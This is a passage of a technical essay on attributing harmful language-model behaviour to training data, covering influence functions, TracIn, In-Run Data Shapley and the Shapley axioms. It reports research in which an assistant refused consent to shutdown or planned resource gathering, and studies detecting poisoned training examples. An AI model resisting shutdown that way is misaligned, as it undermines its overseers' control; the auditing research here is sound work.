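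| Example | Loss gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence ÷ 10 | True leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless medical | (−7, 0) | 7 | 0.71 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Harmless medical (each of 7) | (1, 0) | −1 | −0.71 | −0.125 | −0.14 |
| Reckless financial | (0, −2) | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless financial | (0, 2) | −2 | −0.71 | −1 | −2 |

The influence estimates rank the two reckless examples correctly but are too small. The formula keeps the curvature fixed, but removing an example also removes the curvature it contributed. The error is worst for the financial examples, because deleting one of them halves the curvature in b. Replacing a reckless example with a harmless one leaves the curvature unchanged, so the formula gives the exact change for that edit, a fall in f of 1 for the medical example and 2 for the financial one.

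Dividing by the curvature accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. Seven other medical examples resist changes to a, but only one other financial example resists changes to b. The dot product column leaves out the Hessian, so it ranks the two reckless examples in the wrong order.

The influence scores of all ten examples sum to 0. This always happens at a minimum, because the loss gradients cancel out there.

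### Making a behaviour differentiable

The formula needs the gradient of the behaviour measure, but a measure such as "the share of answers a judge rates as harmful" comes from sampled text, which has no gradient. The probability of each answer, however, does change smoothly with the weights.

The simplest solution is to choose one answer and let f be the logarithm of its probability. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did this for answers such as an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) also tests a contrastive version, which compares each misaligned answer with a corrected one.

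To cover a whole behaviour, an auditor can use the average score s(y) that a judge gives to answers y sampled from the model. The gradient of this average is

∇f = E_y[ (s(y) − m) · ∇ log p_θ(y) ]

where p_θ(y) is the probability of answer y and m is any constant. So the auditor samples some answers, computes the gradient of each one's log-probability, and averages these gradients with the judge's scores as weights. The constant m makes no difference to the expected result, but a good choice reduces noise.

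Paulo and colleagues use a loss of this kind. For each question, they set m to the average score of the misaligned model's ten answers. If four answers scored 9, 8, 1 and 2, for example, their weights would be 4, 3, −4 and −3. A high score means an aligned answer, so measuring misalignment requires reversing the signs of the weights. Centring the scores removes the effect of whatever all the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. Without it, the training examples with the highest attribution scores might be the ones that teach the model to give advice.

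Paulo and colleagues tested whether scores computed this way apply beyond the questions used to compute them. They computed the gradient from half of their questions, evaluated retrained models on all of them, and got the same pattern of results. *Concept Influence*, another 2026 paper, instead represents the behaviour by a direction in the model's internal activations.

### From two weights to billions

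The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it directly. An auditor can reduce the computation by calculating H⁻¹∇f first, once for each behaviour, so that each training example needs only one gradient and one dot product. But the older methods for approximating H⁻¹∇f could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

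Grosse and colleagues replaced these steps with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It works as follows:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights. Its curvature is never negative.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own, smaller curvature matrix.
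3. Approximate each layer's matrix by combining two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together.
4. Use the eigenvectors of the two small matrices to define a set of directions in the layer's weights, and measure the curvature along each direction separately. This is the "eigenvalue correction".
5. Add a constant λ, called damping, to every curvature before dividing by it.

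For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 281 trillion entries. The two small matrices have about 17 million each.

Damping is needed because dividing by a curvature close to zero gives an enormous number, so a few nearly flat directions could determine every score. The amount of damping can change the results a lot. *Correct, Don't Delete* scored 13,698 training examples, some of them poisoned, with several attribution methods and compared the methods on ten groups of examples. A damped influence function got 0.28 with λ = 0.0001 and 0.87 with λ = 10, where higher is better. The 0.87 is probably too high, since the paper used the same ten groups to select the method, and six of them came from an earlier gradient-based ranking.

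Influence functions are now practical to compute for fine-tuning data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used EK-FAC to score about 25,000 examples for a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs.

Auditors also save computation by using only some of the weights. Grosse and colleagues used the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests this shortcut on a tiny language model. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523 and cut the time for each comparison by about a quarter. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as not substantial, but it might matter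 to an auditor.

Adapter methods such as LoRA freeze the original weights and train small added matrices instead. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned their models this way, as did Paulo and colleagues. The frozen weights can't change during fine-tuning, so restricting the gradients to the adapter loses nothing relevant to that stage.

Random projection shrinks the gradients further by multiplying them by a random matrix. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and the scores depend only on these. Paulo and colleagues use a 256-dimensional projection for each part of the network. TRAK, an earlier method, also uses random projection but generally needs several trained models to work well.

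Another option is to avoid the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, point out that the Hessian of a large model has no well-defined inverse. They replace the single trained model with averages over many nearby settings of the weights. They have scaled the method to models of about three billion parameters.

### Gradient dot products and cosines

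The cheapest scores leave out the curvature. If a training step on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate, the behaviour changes by approximately

−η · ∇f(θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ)

TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these changes over all of training. Calculating every example's gradient at every step takes a lot of compute, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. Its results depend on which checkpoints the auditor chooses.

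Paulo and colleagues simplify this further by using only the final checkpoint. They also divide each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. This stops examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it also discards real differences in size. In the toy model, both reckless examples get the same cosine, although removing the financial one has twice the effect.

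Grosse and colleagues found that ignoring the curvature mattered a great deal in practice. On an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response better than the dot product did. The training sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those with the highest dot products had no noticeable connection to it. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that cosine scores largely agreed with EK-FAC, which was only slightly better at choosing data to remove.

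The two results may be compatible. Grosse and colleagues searched a huge and varied pretraining corpus with unnormalised dot products, whereas Paulo and colleagues ranked a few thousand similar pieces of bad advice by cosine similarity. Cosine scores are a reasonable starting point for auditing a narrow fine-tuning set, but for pretraining data the evidence favours including the curvature.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

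Before 2023, the largest models that anyone had analysed with influence functions had about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They usually searched at least ten million sequences of 512 tokens from the pretraining data. Searching the entire corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so they compressed the gradients of many queries and compared each training sequence with all the queries at once.

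The method passed a basic check. When the query was a famous passage, such as part of the Gettysburg Address, the highest-ranked sequences contained that passage.

In some of the answers studied, an assistant seemed to play a misaligned AI. In one, it refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings of words with this answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert.

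For two other queries, in which the assistant planned to gain resources or make as many paperclips as possible, almost all the top sequences were articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating descriptions of such behaviour at an abstract level. They found no near-identical sentences in the training data. Anthropic notes that one would expect to find such sentences if models answered by splicing training sequences together.

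No small group of sequences accounted for an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences had 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the eight queries plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, every sequence had an influence below 1, the level at which one more copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

Word order also had a surprisingly large effect on influence. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote training sentences expressing it in different ways. Sentences with the name at the end strongly influenced the model's ability to complete the fact, but the influence was much weaker when the name came first. In that case, removing the rest of the sentence hardly changed the influence.

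These findings are good evidence about which sequences influence functions flag, but weaker evidence about what caused the assistant's answers. The researchers analysed pretrained models, while the answers came from a larger model that had also been fine-tuned. They also set aside sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they could not tell whether that influence was an error or a real effect. They did not retrain any language model without the flagged sequences to check the scores.

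### In-Run Data Shapley

Unlike the gradient scores discussed so far, In-Run Data Shapley (Wang et al., 2024) comes from the Shapley axioms. It treats each training step as a separate cooperative game and adds up the results.

At step t, the model has weights w_t and trains on a small batch of examples, B_t. Suppose that only the examples in S had contributed to this one update. The resulting change in behaviour is

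v_t(S) = f( w_t − η_t Σ_{z ∈ S ∩ B_t} ∇L(z, w_t) ) − f(w_t)

Wang and colleagues let f be the loss on a validation text, but an auditor could use any differentiable behaviour measure. Since one update changes the weights only slightly, a straight line is a good approximation:

v_t(S) ≈ −η_t Σ_{z ∈ S ∩ B_t} ∇f(w_t)ᵀ∇L(z, w_t)

In this approximate game, each example adds the same amount whichever other examples are present, so that amount is its Shapley value. By linearity, the auditor can add up these values over all steps:

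φ_z ≈ −Σ_{t : z ∈ B_t} η_t · ∇f(w_t)ᵀ∇L(z, w_t)

This is the same formula as the ideal version of TracIn. It is the Shapley value of the approximate game, and also its leave-one-out score and Banzhaf value, because all semivalues agree when marginal effects are constant.

The choice begins to matter with a second-order approximation, which includes interactions within a batch. Suppose two copies of the same harmful example fall in one batch. Either copy alone would raise the share of harmful answers by 35 percentage points, and together they would raise it by 60. Suppose also that each copy moves the weights by one unit, and that the behaviour measure is a quadratic with slope 40 at the start of the step. The first-order formula then gives each copy 40 points, for a total of 80. The second-order formula gives each copy 30, which is the exact Shapley value.

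Wang and colleagues tested both versions while training GPT-2, a small language model. The first-order approximation of a step's effect was usually off by less than 10%, and the second-order one by less than 4%. They also found a way to compute the dot products from quantities that training already produces, without storing a separate gradient for each example. With this method, first-order scores added almost nothing to training time, and second-order scores roughly doubled it.

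They then used the scores to clean a subset of the Pile, a public collection of training text. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values, meaning they made the model worse on the validation data. A model retrained without these texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Influence functions also helped, but slightly less. This tested the scores by actual retraining, but it measured general language ability rather than a harmful behaviour.

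### Which game the axioms describe

The exact in-run scores satisfy all four Shapley axioms for the game V(S) = Σ_t v_t(S). When S is the full dataset, the changes at each step add up to the total change in behaviour during training. By efficiency, the scores also sum to this total, v(D) − v(∅). Retraining-based Shapley values have the same sum if v refers to this one run rather than an average over seeds.

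The games differ for smaller subsets. The retraining game measures how a model trained only on S would behave. V(S) removes the other examples from each update, but every step still starts from weights trained on the full dataset, so there may be no model whose behaviour V(S) describes.

The six-example dataset from earlier shows how much this can matter. Suppose the developer trains on one example at a time, in the order e, c, a2, d, a1, a3, and each example takes full effect immediately. The exact in-run scores are then 60 for a2, 20 for d and 0 for the rest, the same as the credits for the first order in the permutation sampling example. Here a1 gets 0 because the model has already learned the same thing from a2, even though a1 alone is worth 60 points in the retraining game.

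When each batch contains one example, the exact in-run scores depend on the single order in which training saw the examples, whereas the retraining-based Shapley value averages over every order. With larger batches, the in-run scores divide credit among the examples within each batch, but they still depend on the order of the batches.

Which game is better depends on the purpose of the audit. Wang and colleagues argue that people usually want to know what each example contributed to the deployed model, which in-run scores measure directly. A developer deciding what to delete needs to know how the deletion would affect a future training run, and in-run scores can be misleading about that. In the example, a2 has the highest in-run score, but deleting it would change nothing.

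In-run scores also require the auditor to choose the behaviour measure before training starts, or to save checkpoints and approximate the scores later. The fast method assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradients. Wang and colleagues use plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam, so the scores for a model trained with Adam do not correspond exactly to the updates that produced the model.

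## Efficiency: must the scores add up to the whole behaviour?

Efficiency requires the scores to sum to v(D) − v(∅). It is the only axiom that separates the Shapley value from the other semivalues, so an auditor who does the heavy computation that Shapley values require should know what purpose efficiency serves.

The argument for efficiency has three premises:

1. Training on D changed the behaviour by a fixed amount.
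2. The whole change belongs to the examples in D.
3. The purpose of the scores is to divide the change among those examples.

If all three are true, efficiency follows almost trivially, because the shares of a divided total must add up to that total. But in an audit, any of the three can be false.

### How the total depends on the measurement

Nautiyal's three runs differed only in their random seed but ended very differently, so the total is either an average over seeds or the total for one run. In-Run Data Shapley uses the total for one run. Wang and colleagues point out that its scores are deterministic even though training is random, because the game includes the random choices made in that run.

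The total also depends on how the auditor measures the behaviour. Suppose the auditor of the six-example model reports the chance that a user who asks two questions gets at least one harmful answer. If a share p of answers is harmful, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)². Both measures rank any two models in the same order, but the total is now 96 points instead of 80. Each copy's Shapley value rises from 20 to 27.2, while c and d fall from 10 to 7.2 each. If one firm supplied all three copies, its share of the total would rise from 75% to 85%, even though neither measure is wrong.

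Diehl and Wilson (2025) make this complaint in general terms in a workshop paper, *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*. They argue that computing data Shapley requires many decisions that the machine learning task doesn't settle. If the scores are sensitive to those decisions, the fairness that the axioms are supposed to provide is in doubt.

Diehl and Wilson's follow-up, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), measured how sensitive the scores are to three decisions, varying one at a time on five datasets. The decisions were whether to use the squared error or its square root, what relative weight to give false positives, and how to treat very small subsets. A training method may not work on a handful of records, so an analyst may treat any subset below a certain size as empty. In a credit dataset, changing that threshold could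 raise the median record's payment by about five times the average payment, and some payments by fifteen times.

This decision would matter for language models too. With the 6,000 insecure-code examples, a tenth of the Shapley weight falls on subsets of fewer than 600 examples, and it is hard to say how a developer would have fine-tuned on so few. The Banzhaf value gives such subsets almost no weight, and in Diehl and Wilson's tests its rankings barely changed with the threshold, but they were about as unstable as the Shapley rankings under the other two decisions. Leave-one-out does better than either. It uses no small subsets, and its ranking stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the models, because every score is the difference between the same v(D) and one other number.

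Diehl and Wilson also show that a dishonest analyst could, with little extra effort, search the defensible options for the one that most favours a chosen supplier. The analyst's decisions also affect rankings. They moved between 2% and 5% of all records in or out of the lowest-scoring 10%, which is a large change for a list that contains only 10% of the records.

The auditor also chooses the test prompts, which serve as the validation set. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) argue in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* that the structure of the validation set distorts Shapley values even when the training data and model stay fixed.

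### Where the audit starts

The second premise depends on the baseline, v(∅), because the model may already misbehave before the stage of training under audit.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 30% of the time after pretraining, 5% after supervised fine-tuning and 25% after reinforcement learning. If scores must add up to the change in this rate over the audited stages, they total 20 percentage points for the last stage. For the last two stages they total −5 points, even though the final model still gives harmful answers 25% of the time. An audit of all three stages starts from random weights, which produce gibberish and no harmful advice, so the scores total 25 points. A set of rollouts with a score of 10 points would account for 50% of the first total, −200% of the second and 40% of the third.

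The baseline also determines how credit for combinations is divided. Suppose a harmful persona appears only if the model learned about it in pretraining and the fine-tuning data brought it out, and that the two together add 80 points. An audit of fine-tuning uses the pretrained model as its baseline, so it assigns all 80 points to the fine-tuning data. If the auditor also counts the pretraining corpus as a player, the Shapley value gives 40 points to each. Both sets of scores satisfy efficiency, so the axiom can't determine which datasets should count as players. The problem is worst for behaviours that a model inherits largely from earlier training.

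For a fixed list of examples, an error in v(∅) does less damage. The baseline affects an example's Shapley value only through the orders in which that example comes first, and these have a total weight of 1/n. If the auditor of the six-example dataset recorded v(∅) as 6 instead of 0 and changed nothing else, every score would fall by 1 point and the ranking would stay the same. But the harmless recipe would now have a score of −1, and under a payment rule based on the scores, its supplier would be owed money.

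Ordinary classification has a conventional baseline, which *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) sets to the performance of the best constant predictor, a model that gives the same answer to every input. There is no obvious equivalent for a chatbot.

### Why influence scores sum to zero

Influence functions fail efficiency in a peculiar way. At a minimum of the average loss, with no penalty added, the training gradients cancel:

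Σ_i ∇L(z_i, θ̂) = 0

The factor ∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹ is the same for every training example, so it can come outside the sum:

Σ_i I(z_i) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_i ∇L(z_i, θ̂) = 0

This holds for every differentiable behaviour measure. Giving all the examples the same extra weight multiplies the loss by a constant, which doesn't move the minimum and so can't change the behaviour.

If two firms had supplied all the training data for a model at such a minimum, one firm's total would be the negative of the other's, so the scores could never show that both firms were responsible, whatever data they had supplied. The scores can still rank examples, but they aren't shares of the behaviour.

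Weight decay changes the sum. It adds a penalty, (κ/2)‖θ‖², that pulls the weights towards zero, so at the minimum the training gradients have to balance the penalty instead of cancelling. They now sum to −nκθ̂. Dividing the influence scores by n to estimate leave-one-out scores, as before, gives

(1/n) Σ_i I(z_i) = κ ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ θ̂ = −κ · df/dκ

where H now includes the curvature of the penalty. Eaton (2024), in *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning*, derives the same relationship for penalties in general. The sum of the scores shows how the behaviour would respond to a small change in the strength of the penalty.

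With κ = 0.2, the two weights in the earlier example shrink from 1 and 2 to 0.8 and 1, and the behaviour measure falls to 1.8. With no data, the penalty would hold both weights at 0, so the total to divide is 1.8. The estimated leave-one-out scores sum to 0.66.

Even that figure depends on how the penalty is assigned. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) includes a share of the penalty in each example's loss, so removing an example also removes its share. The gradients then cancel again, and the scores sum to zero.

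Language models are rarely at a minimum. *ZOIF* (2026) applies the influence formula to a pretrained checkpoint without the extra training that would bring it close to one. If the average training gradient at such a checkpoint is ḡ, the scores divided by n sum to −∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹ḡ. This sum estimates how much further the behaviour would change if training continued to the minimum.

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) explains the zero sum differently, by showing that influence functions have a hidden baseline. When the loss is the squared error, the baseline is the same dataset with the model's own predictions in place of the correct outputs. Training the model on its own predictions would leave it as it is, so there is no change to divide among the examples. In the two-weight model, the medical examples in this baseline all have recklessness 1. Raising one of them to 8 increases the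 average by 7/8, or 0.875, which equals the influence estimate for the reckless medical example.

Yang and colleagues let the auditor choose the baseline instead. Their method gradually changes the outputs in the baseline dataset into the real ones, retrains at several points along the way, and adds up each example's influence across those points. The scores sum to the difference between the model trained on the real data and the one trained on the baseline, apart from a error due to the limited number of steps. If the baseline contains the same ten examples with recklessness 0, the reckless medical example scores 1, the reckless financial example scores 2 and the harmless ones score 0, which adds up to 3, the whole behaviour. This baseline is more useful than no data for an auditor who wants to know what would have happened if the advice had been safe.

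Gradient scores can also satisfy efficiency by tracking changes in loss during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, defines an idealised score for training on one example at a time. An example's score is the total fall in test loss over the steps that use it, so the scores of all examples sum to the total fall in test loss over training. The definition doesn't extend directly to batches, because there is no obvious way to split a batch's effect among its examples.

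Any method that adds up changes from a starting point to the final model satisfies efficiency in this way. This guarantee is weak, because the in-run scores for the six examples satisfy it and are still misleading about deletions.

### Ranking examples without a total

An auditor who only wants to rank suspect training data or choose what to delete can reject the third premise. Kwon and Zou point out that multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive number breaks efficiency but leaves the order unchanged. Wang and Jia add that the usual performance measures often have no direct connection to money, so there is no particular reason for the scores to sum to v(D).

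This shows that a useful ranking need not satisfy efficiency. But dropping the axiom can change the ranking, because the other semivalues are not rescaled Shapley values. Kwon and Zou's proposal, Beta Shapley, is a family of semivalues with two parameters. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, Beta(16,1) puts most of its weight on small subsets, and Beta(1,16) is close to leave-one-out. In the six-example dataset, Beta(16,1) gives each copy 53.3 points and gives c and d 1.2 points each. Beta(1,16) reverses the order, giving each copy 0.4 points and c and d 18.8 points each. An auditor who gives up efficiency therefore needs some other reason to choose one semivalue over the rest.

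Kwon and Zou's reason is that, as a subset grows, the effect of adding one more example usually shrinks while the random variation in its estimated effect grows. They put wrong labels on 10% of the examples in datasets of 200 and measured the average effect of each example at every subset size. The wrongly labelled examples stood out in small subsets, but in subsets of more than 150 they were indistinguishable from the rest. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight, so it includes many measurements that are mostly noise.

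Kwon and Zou then compared how well the methods found wrong labels in 15 datasets. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that had wrong labels with the share of wrong labels that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1. Beta(16,1) averaged 0.458, the Shapley value 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178. But when they deleted the lowest-scoring examples and retrained, the Shapley value did slightly better than the others. They attribute this to deletion starting from the full dataset, where large subsets matter more. A developer repairing a model also starts from the full dataset.

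Wang and Jia also argue for the Banzhaf value because of noise, in their case the noise from training. They scored 20 photographs, five of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The Banzhaf rankings were similar across runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.856, while the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.038 and 0.001.

They also prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest "safety margin" of any semivalue. Suppose two examples differ in their average effect by at least τ at every subset size. The total error in the measurements of v is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all subsets, and the safety margin is the smallest total error that could reverse the two examples' order. For a dataset of 20 examples, the safety margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for the Banzhaf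 value.

The Banzhaf value's advantage is real, but 512τ is a smaller margin than it seems. Twenty examples have about a million subsets, so if every measurement is off by σ, the combined error is 1,024σ. The guarantee therefore covers errors of up to τ/2 per measurement for the Banzhaf value, but only about τ/100 for the Shapley value. This is the worst case, and the Shapley value may tolerate real training noise better than this suggests.

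A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. In Wang and Jia's own search for wrong labels, the Banzhaf value came first on only six of 13 datasets, while the Shapley value and Beta(4,1) came first on three each.

An independent replication also found mixed results. Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, computed scores on nine datasets, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained simple classifiers. The Banzhaf value was the best method for finding influential examples, and on eight of the nine datasets it outperformed the method they had set out to replicate. It also required training about a hundredth as many models as the other semivalues. But it was poor at finding wrong labels, while the Shapley value did well. Beta Shapley did much worse than the Shapley value on that task, contrary to Kwon and Zou's results.

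Removing the highest-scoring examples and measuring how far v falls is closer to what an audit does, so this is reasonable evidence for trying the Banzhaf value first. However, it comes from training sets of at most 500 examples, and the rankings were unstable for nearly every method. With the Shapley value and Beta Shapley, no example stayed among the top scorers in all 20 runs. The Banzhaf value was usually more stable, but still not good. Because the main classifier trained deterministically, Semmler and de Benito Delgado attribute the instability to the limited number of sampled subsets, not training noise.

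### Dividing a bill among suppliers

The third premise does hold when somebody has to pay. Suppose each percentage point of harmful answers in the six-example model costs $100,000, for a total of $8 million. Bills based on Shapley values would add up to exactly $8 million, while bills based on Banzhaf values would add up to $6.5 million. Bills based on leave-one-out scores would add up to only $4 million and would charge nothing to the firm that supplied the three copies.

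The auditor could scale up the Banzhaf bills to total $8 million. The firm with the copies would then owe about $5.54 million. But if the auditor billed separately for the 60-point effect and the 20-point effect, scaling each set of bills to its own total, that firm would owe $6 million. Scaling therefore restores efficiency but breaks linearity, and Shapley's theorem implies that it had to violate some axiom. Kwon and Zou prove a related result, that two semivalues that always have the same sum must be identical.

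Defenders of efficiency can also argue that shares of a total make suppliers easier to compare. A supplier with 60 of the 80 points accounts for three quarters of the behaviour, and anyone can compare that with its share in another model. Even Diehl and Wilson grant that summing to the total gives the Shapley value a "distinctive interpretive significance". Banzhaf values can show that one supplier's score is three times another's, but they have no natural total to divide by. This is a good argument for using shares to set payments, but it doesn't show that a share predicts how removing the supplier would change the behaviour.

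Shares also shrink as the number of suppliers grows. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier whose data stays the same while others join, drawn at random from a common population. If v varies smoothly with the mix of data, the supplier's Shapley value shrinks roughly in proportion to log(I)/I, where I is the number of suppliers. Going from 10 suppliers to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 5.5. The value also depends on how the supplier's data differs from everyone else's in ways that affect v, so a supplier of entirely typical data gets even less.

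A single example's share is usually too small to measure directly. Semmler and de Benito Delgado note that efficiency pushes Shapley values closer together as a dataset grows, and they doubt that such scores are stable enough to be useful in data markets.

Efficiency is therefore most useful when a few large suppliers have to split a cost, which is also when exact Shapley values are feasible to compute. The suppliers would still have to agree on the behaviour measure, the baseline and the treatment of small subsets, and should do so before anyone computes a score, because otherwise each could pick the defensible options that lower its own share of the cost.

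## Null player: does a zero score clear an example?

An auditor who sees a score of zero and concludes that the example had no effect is relying on the converse of the null player axiom, not on the axiom itself:

- Axiom: if Δ_i(S) = 0 for every subset S, then φ_i = 0.
- Converse: if φ_i = 0, then Δ_i(S) = 0 for every subset S.

The null player axiom doesn't imply that an example with a zero score had no effect. A method that scored every example zero would satisfy the axiom, along with symmetry and linearity, and would clear the entire dataset. The axiom does protect against blaming examples that had no effect, because an exactly computed score can only be nonzero if the example changed the behaviour in at least one subset.

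Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, discuss this gap for databases, where the scores measure how far each record is responsible for a query's answer. They call the axiom "desirable but insufficient" and strengthen it to require that irrelevant records score zero and all others score above zero. They study only queries where adding records can never make a true answer false, and training data doesn't guarantee an equivalent property.

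### Redundant examples

When examples are redundant, one can contribute and still get a leave-one-out score of zero, so leave-one-out fails the converse of the null player axiom. In the six-example dataset, an auditor who cleared every example with a score of zero would clear all three copies, which are the source of 60 of the 80 points.

Redundancy can also cause the opposite error, overestimating influence. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) considers two near-duplicates that each look highly influential, although adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. Summing their scores overestimates their joint effect. The paper's method adds a term for the interaction between each pair of examples. On six combinations of dataset and model, it predicted the effects of removing groups much better than earlier influence methods did.

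Testing pairs isn't always enough, though. If an auditor retrained the six-example model without each example in turn, then without each pair, the copies would still look harmless, because removing any two of them changes nothing. An auditor can guard against this with little compute by grouping similar texts and deleting whole groups. This catches copies with similar wording, but not examples that teach the same behaviour in different words.

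### Examples the model has already fitted

An influence function multiplies everything by the example's own loss gradient. When that gradient is zero, the influence is zero for every behaviour measure.

Suppose we add a ninth medical example, with recklessness 1, to the two-weight model's training data. The average recklessness of the medical examples is still 1, so the new example's gradient is 1 − 1 = 0, and its influence and leave-one-out scores are both exactly zero. But if the developer then deletes the example with recklessness 8, the average falls only to 1/8, and all of that remaining recklessness comes from the ninth example, despite its zero scores.

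A classifier's gradients shrink as it becomes confident in the correct label. With two possible labels and the usual loss, the gradient at the model's output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. That size is 0.5 when the model is guessing and 0.001 when p is 0.999.

Dividing by the curvature can offset much of the gradient's shrinkage, because the curvature shrinks too. Suppose one weight affects only ten copies of a harmful example in a dataset of 1,000, so that the average loss has a curvature of 0.01 · p(1 − p) in that weight. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the gradient divided by the curvature falls only from 200 to about 100. But with damping of λ = 0.01, it falls from 40 to 0.1, so the problem returns in large models, which need damping.

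Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this the "low-loss penalty". They trained image classifiers to distinguish 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "airplane". Without the added images, the models classified handwritten digits almost at random. With them, the models always called a zero an airplane, so the added images clearly caused that prediction. But the models fitted the added images so well that their losses were generally several orders of magnitude smaller than the other pictures' losses. None of the standard influence methods consistently put the added images among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked pictures of frogs highest.

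To fix this, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, as cosine scores do. With this change, their measure of how highly the 150 images ranked improved by up to 25 times. The best results came from averaging such scores over checkpoints throughout training. Earlier checkpoints help because the model hasn't yet fitted the examples. The idealised score in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* has the same advantage.

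The classifiers were small, but the failure is more worrying because Hammoudeh and Lowd had designed the task to be unrealistically easy. Auditors should be especially careful with fine-tuning data that the model has seen several times, and should save early checkpoints where possible.

### Positive and negative effects that cancel

The Shapley value averages an example's effect over all subsets, giving each some positive weight. If adding the example never lowers the behaviour, none of these effects is negative, so the average can be zero only if every effect is zero. A zero score therefore shows that the example has no effect in any subset. The same is true if adding the example never raises the behaviour. This argument also works for the Banzhaf value, but not for leave-one-out, which considers only one subset.

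Real training data can push in both directions. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on two examples. In x, a user asks for a film villain's dialogue and the assistant supplies dangerous medical advice. In y, the assistant gives such advice to an ordinary patient. The shares of harmful answers, in percentage points, are:

| Training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| x | 20 |
| y | 60 |
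| x and y | 40 |

With both examples, the model partly learns to keep dangerous advice for villains. The Shapley value of x is

φ_x = ½ · (20 − 0) + ½ · (40 − 60) = 0

and y gets all 40 points. But x is not a null player. Deleting x alone raises the behaviour to 60, and deleting y alone leaves 20 points that come entirely from x.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found similar zeros when scoring a classifier's input features. One of their classifiers has three inputs that can each be 0 or 1. It outputs the second input if the first is 1, and the third input if the first is 0. The Shapley values explain its output when all three inputs are 1, with v(S) defined as the average output when the inputs in S stay at 1 and the others vary at random. Fixing the first input raises this average by a quarter if only the second is already fixed,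 and lowers it by a quarter if only the third is. It has no effect if neither or both of them are fixed. The two changes cancel, so the first input's Shapley value is exactly 0, even though it determines which of the other two inputs the classifier outputs.

An auditor can guard against cancellation by also averaging the absolute values of an example's marginal effects, which permutation sampling already estimates. For x this average is 20. Without noise, it would be zero only for a null player. But taking absolute values makes the average nonlinear in the behaviour measure, and with noisy measurements it will be above zero for every example.

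Even a true null player in one dataset can cause harm in another. If the six-example dataset had no d, c would change nothing in any subset, and its score of zero would be correct. A developer who then reused c in a dataset containing d could add 20 points of harmful behaviour. The distributional Shapley value of Ghorbani and colleagues makes an example's score depend less on any one dataset by averaging it over many datasets drawn from the same source. But if examples like d are rare in that source, c's average will still be close to zero.

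### Overdetermined causes

The basic legal test for causation in negligence is whether the damage would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. Leave-one-out scoring applies the same test to training examples. The test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes and each would have been enough. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start. When both occur, the fire would have started without the match, but few people would conclude that the arsonist did not cause it.

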